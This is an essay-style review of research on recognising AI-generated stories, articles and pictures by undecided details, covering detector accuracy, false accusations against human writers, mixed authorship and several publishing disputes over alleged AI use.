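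These results suggest that looking for the reasons behind an article works better than looking for a formal tone, at least when a new model has learned to sound casual. They are not conclusive, because only one expert used each method and Expert 1 did nearly as well by noticing other things, including names. (The name Emily or Sarah appeared in about two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude.) The experts' explanations may also leave out clues they used without realising it.

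All the articles in this study came from 2024 models. StoryScope covers newer models from late 2025 and early 2026, but it tested a classifier, not readers. Neither result necessarily holds for models from late 2026.

Knowing a subject well does not seem to be enough to recognise AI-generated text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on people's ability to recognise AI content, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In another, eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows could not tell whether applicants' personal statements were human or generated. These readers know what such texts are for, so they should be good at noticing a detail with no reason behind it. Their poor results suggest that the experts in the 2025 study succeeded largely because they knew how language models write.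 But personal statements may be a hard case, since human applicants also fill them with sentences that could describe almost anyone.

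## Does the sign survive better generators?

Readers and classifiers have recognised the work of models from 2024 to early 2026. Whether missing decisions will also identify the work of later models depends on how those models improve. They can make fewer errors, produce works that as a group resemble human works more closely, plan the details of those works, and learn more about the person using them. These improvements often arrive together, but they affect the sign differently.

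### Cleaner pictures

Gwern Branwen makes the clearest case that the sign will last. According to *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, people who want a good picture will have to keep supplying information "regardless of how well image generators fix their remaining issues". The generator has no information about which article the picture is for or what the author wants to say with it. Branwen is sure that a language model such as GPT-4.5 already understands every idea behind the error page's picture of an eye in a jar. But the model had no information that the page needed those ideas, and fixing a mangled hand would not have supplied it.

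Fewer errors would still save the user work. Branwen estimates that selecting, erasing and enlarging wasted about 25 of the picture's 65 bits, partly because many samples were malformed or missed the point. A perfect model could reach the exact picture in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing the best of four. Each choice carries at most two bits, so the user would still supply up to 60 bits, but could use them all to decide what the picture means.

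Tests of recent image models support the view that cleaner pictures still contain defaults, the predictable details a model adds when the prompt doesn't specify them. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) gave four models 1,831 neutral prompts and scored how stereotyped the pictures were, from 0 to 5. Stable Diffusion 3 matched the prompt in 78% of its pictures and scored 3.22, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 matched it in 99.6% and scored 3.49, the highest of the four.

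In *ACVA-Bench*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) left even more for the models to decide. They gave six image models a single abstract Chinese word, such as the word for loyalty, and asked for a picture that expressed it. Each model drew each of 150 words three times. GPT Image 2 did best, with 90% of its pictures expressing the concept well enough to pass, but it was also the least varied. For 112 of the 150 words, its three pictures differed less than the median in both appearance and metaphor, compared with 65 words for the next most repetitive model. It kept showing marriage as wedding rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT Image 2, because a weak model can look varied by missing the concept in three different ways.

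Branwen's argument therefore holds as a claim about what a picture contains, because removing errors adds nothing about the author's purpose. But viewers may not notice that the purpose is missing. Human illustrators also draw rings for marriage, so viewers can't tell from a single picture of rings whether a generator made it. Cleaner rendering also removes much of the evidence that expert judges have cited, such as Ilzo's arches that trail off or hair that flows the wrong way. The undecided details would remain, but no nearby error would draw attention to them.

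### A perfect imitation of human work

Suppose that a generator's works had exactly the same distribution as human works, so that every combination of details was equally common in both. If 95% of the gates that people paint had matching columns, so would 95% of the generated ones. The total variation distance between the two distributions would be zero, so a detector that saw only the work could do no better than guess, even if it checked whether the details fitted together. The strongest version of the durability claim, that an audience could recognise missing decisions however good generators became, is therefore false for a viewer who knows nothing about the author.

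A judge who knows the author's context can check the work against it. In the picture book example, the dog is equally likely to run away or stay at the end. A human illustrator who makes the leash match the ending nine times out of ten will draw it on half of all covers. A generator that hasn't seen the story can produce the same rate by drawing the leash at random. Someone who sees only the covers can't tell the two apart by the leash, but an editor who has read the manuscripts will find that it fits the ending on 90% of the human covers and 50% of the generated ones.

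We can calculate how much this helps. Let p(x,c) be the probability that a human author is in context c and makes work x. The generator produces x with the same overall probability p(x), but independently of the context, so its probability for the same pair is p(x)·p(c). The evidence that a person made the work is then

log2( p(x,c) / (p(x)·p(c)) )

A leash that fits the ending gives log2(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, in favour of a human illustrator. One that doesn't fit gives log2(0.1/0.5), or 2.32 bits against. Averaged over human covers, the evidence is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. This average is by definition the mutual information I(X;C), so the evidence that remains after a perfect imitation equals the information that human works contain about their context.

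Half a bit of information is too little to judge a single cover. If a book had ten such details, each tied independently to a different part of the story, an editor could classify the book as generated if fewer than eight fit the story. That rule would catch about 95% of generated works and wrongly flag 7% of human ones. But real details are seldom independent, and many human works, such as stock photographs, have few details tied to any particular context.

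The gap also shrinks when the prompt includes some of the context. Suppose the context determines the prompt U, and the generator's works for that prompt have the same distribution as human works from all the contexts that lead to it. The gap is then I(X;C|U), the information a human work gives about its context to someone who already knows the prompt. If the user mentions that the dog runs away, the generator can draw the leash for the same reason as the illustrator, and the editor loses the advantage on that detail.

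This version of the durability claim holds in principle, but only for judges, such as editors and teachers, who have information about the author that the generator lacks. It doesn't help a stranger who finds a picture online.

### Are generators becoming as varied as people?

Generators are still far from a perfect imitation. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models. The study converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto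 for a self-help page, word for word.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study had no human answers for comparison. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but the raw figures exaggerate it.

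Jiang and colleagues asked models for metaphors about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. This is the best-known example of sameness, but it is an extreme one, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Different prompts also made the answers more varied, so a user can avoid some of the sameness without retraining the model.

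*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models in 13 languages with human answers to the same prompts. The models' answers cluster together, while the human answers spread thinly over the same range of meanings.

Whether this sameness is growing depends on how researchers measure it. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On one task, thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a shoe, the average distance (one minus similarity) between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from the Hivemind study, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32.

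*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures instead of one, on 15 fairly small open models from 2024 to 2026. It too found that the overall meaning of different models' answers had converged, by 10%. But when compared sentence by sentence, the answers had moved 9.6% further apart, and their endings differed far more than before. Different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly, while each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of 22.

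A model that repeats itself more is easier to recognise once a detector has been trained on enough of its output. But if models differ more from one another, a detector trained on one will work less well on the next.

At least in news writing, newer models have become more fluent but less like people. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared two generations of models with human news articles from two periods. The newer models' writing was less varied in grammar and vocabulary than the older models', while the human articles were equally varied in both periods.

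### Where the sameness comes from

Training on human preferences is only one cause of this narrowing, though it is often blamed for it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published a version after every stage of training. The developers first fine-tuned one line of models on answers from just two other models, which removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. Preference training removed only another 4%. A second line, fine-tuned on a broader set of examples, lost 38% at that stage and another 23% in preference training. Both lines ended up with a little over a third of the original variety.

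A third line skipped both stages and kept 93%. But its stories were no better than the base model's, while the other two lines beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. The training that causes sameness also produces better stories, so developers have a reason to accept some sameness.

The preferences may already exist before any of this training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors that had nothing to do with time. The model learned the format but still mostly compared time to a river. When the researchers added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still wrote about a river 48% of the time. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies a model's preferences but doesn't introduce new ones. Their results limit that conclusion, because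 five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to adopt it, and a developer could easily add that many.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) developed a more general remedy in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They trained a model to begin each text with a short label that gives details such as the topic and the people involved. Later training taught the model how to answer once it had a label, but didn't change how it chose labels. The resulting loss of variety was up to six times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety with its base model. The researchers measured variety in names, settings, genres and narrative structure, so the method affects more than wording.

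Developers could probably make lighthouses and characters named Elias less common in generated stories. That would weaken a statistical trace without adding any authorial decisions. If a model draws its settings at random from a wider range, one story might take place in a harbour and the next in a quarry, but there would be no more reason for the quarry than there was for the lighthouse.

### Plots are hard to edit but may be easy to train

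Russell and colleagues make a different argument in StoryScope. They expect narrative choices to remain useful for detection after developers and users have removed the familiar signs of style, because changing a story's structure takes a substantial rewrite. This is convincing as applied to users, who can replace "delve" in a second but would have to rewrite several scenes to add a subplot to a 5,000-word story. Their editing test changed only the style of finished stories.

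Instead of editing each finished story, a developer can reward flashbacks and unexplained endings during training so that later stories have more of them. StoryScope's 30 most dependable features could serve as a training target, since they reach a macro-F1 of 84.8% on their own and a language model can score any story on them. A developer could reward stories that score like human ones, much as Krea used its fault detector to train against extra fingers. Russell and colleagues cite work that improved small models' long stories by using human-written stories as a standard for rewards during training. Fine-tuning on authors' books has already defeated detectors on short passages.

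Russell and colleagues tried the classifier only on ordinary models and edited stories, so it is untested whether narrative choices would outlast retraining. They may last anyway, because developers have little incentive to train them away if raters like stories with a clear theme and a tidy ending. The sign would then survive because customers don't mind it, like the two-pixel patterns in images, but it could vanish if a company decided to sell messier fiction.

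StoryScope also measures only what is inside the story, which a good enough generator could reproduce. It leaves out evidence that even a perfect imitation couldn't remove. The scheme of narrative features it builds on has categories for an author's motivation and for paratext, the material around a text, such as its title and preface. Russell and colleagues excluded both because they depend on outside context that the researchers did not have.

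### Generators that plan before they draw

The arguments so far assume that nobody decided the details a generator filled in. Tomas Pueyo, who named the problem "shallow intent", doesn't expect that to last. In Uncharted Territories, he describes generating a picture of a family in the Mesopotamian city of Ur around 2000 BC. After about 20 attempts, he asked an AI model what was wrong with the picture. The reply listed problems with the grinding stones, the oven, the loom, the sheep, the windows and the clothes. A human illustrator would have consulted a historian before drawing them. Pueyo is sure that AI systems will eventually have that conversation internally, and expects them to add "much more depth of intent" in the long term. The model he consulted evidently already had much of the knowledge, but nobody had used it before the picture was generated.

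OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode", released in April, that can reason, search the web and use other tools while making a picture, to turn a basic prompt into "a well-researched and thought-through final image". According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), OpenAI also said that the model's better sense of composition and taste would make its images feel less AI-generated. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, but independent tests show that recent systems can work out details that the prompt only implies.

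*GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of hard problems for image models, includes a task with three meshing gears of 10, 20 and 40 teeth. Each starts with one red tooth pointing straight up, and the first gear then makes a full turn. This turns the second gear halfway, so its red tooth points down, and the third a quarter of the way, so its red tooth points sideways. GPT Image 2 drew this correctly, but a competitor, Seedream, did not. The second gear's red tooth points down for a reason connected with the rest of the picture, whereas no such reason is apparent for the man walking towards the burning ships. The prompt still leaves open which way the first gear turns, so the third gear's red tooth could point left or right.

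The language model that prepares the prompt probably does much of the planning. *GenOlympiad* warns against tasks whose answer can be put into words, because a program can solve the problem first and give the image model a simple description. *WorldCast* (2026), which tests whether image models can predict how a scene will change, offers more direct evidence. When the researchers had GPT-6 expand the prompts for Google's Nano Banana Pro, the model's results improved substantially on two levels of the test, though it still trailed OpenAI's image models. Giving GPT Image 2 a newer language model helped only marginally, so better planning does not always produce a better picture.

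Unlike gears and mirrors, a leash has no right answer, and for such details planning may lead to the same choice every time. A bird is a sensible symbol of freedom, and a model that chooses it by reasoning has a better claim to have decided on it than one that draws it by default. But if the reasoning always ends at the bird, the pictures will be as alike as before. In fiction, Karouzos and colleagues found that a reasoning model's stories became slightly more varied when they stopped it from reasoning before it wrote. They suggest that the reasoning imposes a template on the story.

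Planning therefore weakens the premise that generators fill in details without a purpose, but some statistical traces remain. A detector that looked for details without a reason would miss a well-planned picture of a bird, but one that had counted the birds in a thousand earlier pictures might still flag it because of how often they appeared.

### Generators that know the user

A system can't work out facts about the author that nothing in its input reveals, however carefully it plans. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a program that adds several planning steps to an image generator. The paper calls the difference between what the user provides and what the generator needs the "Context Gap". The program lists the questions that a request leaves open, then tries to answer each one by reasoning or by searching for text or pictures. It writes a detailed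 prompt from the answers and generates a picture. Another model compares the picture with a checklist, and the program revises the prompt if anything is missing. The program could catch the wrong loom in Ur before the user saw it.

The paper expresses the whole process in one formula:

p_agent(y | c_u) = Σ_τ p(τ | c_u) · p_gen(y | c(τ))

Here c_u is what the user provides, τ is one possible series of planning steps, c(τ) is the context that those steps produce, and y is the picture. The author's situation appears on the right-hand side only through c_u. By the data processing inequality, the planning steps therefore can't add information about the author beyond what c_u contains, unless a search finds something the author has published. But they can make much better use of what c_u contains. A search for Mesopotamian looms improves what the picture conveys about Ur without adding anything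 about why Pueyo wanted it.

Memory is different because it increases c_u. Zhang and colleagues' program keeps earlier conversations and builds a profile of the user, which can include their profession and preferred visual style. Branwen concedes that Midjourney might have identified the purpose of the picture of the eye if it had had access to everything on the website.

Current products also give users more ways to convey their decisions to the generator. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) describes features for sketching a layout and for placing comments directly on a picture. The model also keeps earlier changes more reliably through a long series of edits. An illustrator who sketches the man's position, corrects the direction of his gaze and removes the leash has decided all three, even though the generator drew every line. The same release lets users start from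 templates for posters and flyers and reuse other people's prompts, which makes it just as easy to produce a polished picture with hardly any decisions.

If a generator is given the manuscript and the author's wishes for the cover, it can put the dog on a leash because the dog will run away. An editor with the same information will find nothing out of place. The argument from context fails for such a work, since the judge has no information that the generator lacked. Judges could still recognise work made from short prompts with little detail, but only if they had more information than the generator did.

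Nobody has shown how well such judges would do. A direct test would have illustrators and generators make covers for the same unpublished stories. Some generators would receive only a title, others a summary and others the full manuscript, and half of the judges would read the story before seeing the covers. If the argument from context is right, the judges who had read the story should do better at identifying the generated covers, and their advantage should shrink as the generators receive more of the story. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark comes closest, with 730 tasks that include remembering a user's profile, but it checks whether each picture meets a list of requirements, not whether anyone could tell that a machine had made it.

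## Wrong accusations and works of mixed authorship

In May 2026 the Commonwealth Short Story Prize chose "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, as its Caribbean winner. Within a week, people on social media alleged that an AI model had written it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes an earlier winner, Kevin Jared Hosein, who said the story "lacks intentionality behind the strangeness" and that none of its metaphors serve the characters or the narrative. The prize had praised the story for its "confidence and restraint". Nazir says he wrote it, and the organisers have stood by him.

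Hosein could be right about the metaphors even if Nazir wrote every word, because human works also contain undecided details. Hosein's judgement is at most some evidence of AI use, and how much it should change anyone's mind depends partly on how likely AI use was to begin with.

### How many flagged works are generated

Suppose a magazine receives 10,000 human stories and 100 generated ones, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the human stories and correctly flags 90% of the generated ones. It flags 100 human stories and 90 generated ones, so more than half of the flagged stories are human. If the 10,100 stories were split evenly between human and generated, the detector would flag about 50 human stories and 4,545 generated ones, and only about 1% of the flagged stories would be human.

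The same reasoning applies to a single work:

odds after = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

A person looking for missing decisions is unlikely to be as accurate as this detector. The most accurate group in Scott Alexander's art test was right about 68% of the time. Suppose a judge is that accurate on both generated and human pictures. The judge then flags 68% of generated pictures and 32% of human ones, so a generated picture is 2.125 times as likely to be flagged. If an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that a cover is generated, the odds are 1 to 9. When the judge flags the cover, the odds rise to 2.125 to 9, a chance of about 19%, so it is still probably human work.

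Asking more judges helps if they make different mistakes. If seven independent judges of this kind all called the cover generated, the chance that it was generated would rise to about 96%. But people often share mistaken assumptions. In Alexander's test, 84% of participants thought a human artist's picture of a giant ship was AI-generated. Seven participants picked at random would all have been wrong about it roughly 30% of the time.

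### Who is at risk

A false-positive rate is an average, and some people's work is much more likely to be flagged than others'. *The uncomfortable tension caused by AI in artistic non-realism*, an article in the student newspaper TechNews, describes an anonymous artist who expressed experiences of mental illness through pictures that seemed to fall apart, with broken lines, unnaturally bent limbs and misspelled signs. The writer had seen the artist work this way well before image generators became common. After repeated false accusations, the artist largely gave up the style. This is only one case, but a viewer looking for missing decisions could make the same mistake without knowing what the picture was about.

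Writers of formulaic prose have a similar problem. The research review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a finding that detectors are especially likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers. A scientist may choose carefully which studies to discuss and still describe them in stock phrases. Personal habits can also attract suspicion. Some of Nazir's critics pointed to his dashes. Global Voices counted about 28 in 3,385 words, or 8.3 per thousand, which is well within the range that Freeburg found in human essays.

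*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums about autism and from general forums. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Predictable wording doesn't explain the gap, because the posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable. The difference is small, and the researchers had to infer from the forum who was likely to be autistic. The result also provides little evidence about current detectors.

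The best-known evidence of bias concerns people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but almost none of the eighth-graders' essays. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had unusually predictable wording. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector, so a teacher who kept trying detectors could have found grounds to accuse almost any of these writers. The two sets of essays also differed in topic and in the writers' ages, which may explain part of the gap.

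*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoided that problem by comparing academic manuscripts by non-native writers before and after a native speaker edited them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rates of 13 freely available detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. If every detector penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered all the rates.

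The 61% figure therefore doesn't apply to detectors in general, but the risk remains. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers and did not test Pangram or GPTZero, so it can't show whether those products treat native and non-native writers equally. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but it also misses much of the text from recent models. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, has reported a significant difference between the two groups only for texts under 300 words, according to Chambers and Kelley.

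### The withdrawal of *Shy Girl*

In February 2025 Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor forces her to live as his pet. The publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November and planned a US edition for spring 2026. By then, many readers had said they saw signs of AI in the prose.

In March 2026 The New York Times gave Hachette evidence suggesting that the novel was AI-generated. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Hachette cancelled the US edition the next day. It also discontinued the British edition, which had sold 1,800 print copies. Hachette said that it had carried out a thorough review, and that it requires submissions to be original and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, argued in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026)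 that such decisions tend to reflect the market more than ethical principle, and that Hachette became concerned after readers and reviewers objected.

Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She told The New York Times that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version used AI without her knowledge. She said she couldn't explain exactly how because she planned to take legal action.

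According to Russell and colleagues, the novel had been flagged as about 78% AI-generated. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't settle the dispute, because an editor could change most of the sentences by pasting each chapter into a language model, and a detector can't show whether the author or the editor did so. Looking for missing decisions wouldn't settle it either, because by Ballard's account she decided the plot, but many of the details in the sentences might be a model's defaults.

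### Works that people and generators make together

People and generators can share the work in many other ways. A novelist might plan every scene and have a model write the sentences. A text detector would probably flag the result, even though the novelist decided the plot, the characters and the ending. Another writer might ask a model for a complete story and then rewrite its sentences. That story could pass as human while keeping the tidy plot the model gave it.

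An illustrator could generate 300 pictures of a ruined gate, choose one and repaint it so that the columns match and the ornaments make sense. The artist Ilzo's objections to such a gate would no longer apply. A program could still find traces of the generator in the sky, which the illustrator had not repainted.

Some writers use AI without publishing any generated sentences. Literary Hub's *Why can't human editors identify AI?* quotes the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle, who has AI tools argue against her thesis and suggest cuts. Those tools can affect what she argues and leaves out. The same article describes the reviewer Alex Preston, who admitted that an AI tool had helped draft a New York Times review containing language from a review in The Guardian. A detector that labeled both writers' work "AI" would not distinguish between these uses, and one that looked only for generated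 wording might find nothing in McArdle's columns.

Mixed texts are also harder to classify. The forensic linguistics review cites research showing that detectors do poorly when human and AI passages alternate frequently, when the passages are short, or when people have edited generated sentences. Reuters Institute reporter Marina Adami gave Pangram a short ChatGPT answer and then the same answer after editing it by hand. Pangram's verdict changed from "AI generated" to "moderately AI assisted". The second label is more useful than a yes or no, but an editor still can't tell from it what the person contributed.

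Organisations also differ on how much AI use they allow. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival bans the use of language models to "generate, edit, revise, summarize, or otherwise assist" with a submission to its story contest. ProudlyHuman, which certifies work as human-made, allows a minimal amount of generative AI. Hachette asks authors to disclose their use of it. A story whose author used a chatbot to correct its grammar would break the festival's rule but might still qualify for the certificate. Even knowing exactly what percentage of a story was generated wouldn't resolve this, because the generated 5% could be a description of the weather or the final twist.

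### Asking for drafts and reasons

A maker can offer evidence that the finished work doesn't contain. The Reuters Institute suggests that an editor with doubts about a reporter could compare the article with the reporter's earlier work, discuss how the reporter wrote it and ask for the document's history.

Drafts are particularly useful for judging decisions because they can show that a detail changed for a reason. Suppose an illustrator's first sketch for a book cover has a dog on a leash because the dog runs away at the end of the story. The author then changes the ending so that the dog stays, and the next sketch has no leash. From the finished cover alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the illustrator left out the leash deliberately or out of habit.

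But drafts can mislead in both directions. Someone can fake them by asking a generator for rough versions and notes, or by retyping a generated story in a program that records every change. Honest writers may have no drafts, or drafts that look suspicious. Nazir has said that health problems prevent him from typing for long, so he dictates his stories and edits little on the keyboard. A record of dictated text could show long passages appearing at once, much like pasted text.

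Suppose 80% of honest writers can produce convincing drafts, compared with 10% of people who submit generated work. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If the initial probability that a work was generated is 19%, convincing drafts lower it to about 3%, and their absence raises it to about 52%. Even in the second case, there is still a large chance that the writer is honest, so failing to produce drafts shouldn't be treated as proof.

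Two publishing disputes show how little such records may settle. In July 2026 Jerry Falade's agents withdrew his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* after a publisher bought it in a deal worth over $2 million. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), the agents said they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved" and that parts of his account had changed. They did not say that AI had written the novel. Falade says he used AI only for research. According to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), he said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages about the book.

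In October the Quebec publisher Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien over alleged AI use. An outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, but Boréal said it couldn't establish exactly how he had used AI, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author…* (2026). Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) reported in *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards to losing his publisher* that Orélien has said he began the book in 2017. That was years before ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out later use of AI. The markers alone don't show whether a program rewrote a chapter or corrected its spelling.

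Asking for reasons has similar problems, though a good answer can connect details that the judge had not thought to connect, such as a missing leash and a changed ending. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at a Texas medical school, told Global Voices that some trainee doctors' spoken case presentations were weaker than their written reports. Somebody else might have written the reports, but people working in a second language may also write better than they speak. Authors can't always explain decisions they made unconsciously. Someone who submitted a generated work could invent reasons for its details or ask a language model to supply them.

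### Judging emptiness instead of origin

Some editors may not need to know who wrote a text. *Slop detection, not AI detection*, an essay promoting its author's free editing tool, argues that they should ask whether a piece is worth publishing. They can check what a reader would lose if a paragraph were deleted, or whether a claim about one company would fit almost any other. The essay's example is a sentence announcing that a new review process has "dramatically improved" a team's work. An editor can ask what changed and how anyone measured the improvement, whoever wrote the sentence.

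This approach avoids many of the harms of a wrong accusation. A writer whose paragraph seems empty has to revise or defend it, but doesn't have to prove that a machine didn't write it. The evidence also better supports using missing decisions this way, because the judge only has to be right about the detail. But the copy-editors in the study by Shaib and colleagues often disagreed about which texts were slop, so the verdict may still be unfair to the writer.

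In some settings, the origin of a work matters however good the work is. An examination is meant to show what a student can do, and an excellent generated essay doesn't show that. Publishing contracts often require an author's own work, partly for legal reasons. In the United States, copyright does not protect purely AI-generated material, so a publisher could pay for a novel that anyone else was free to copy.

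Origin matters most when a text serves as evidence. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that in May 2026 readers discovered source material in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* that AI had invented or that appeared to be fabricated. This material included quotations attributed to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. An invented quotation can be specific, relevant and well phrased, so a test for emptiness could easily miss it. An editor would do better to ask Barrett whether she had said it.
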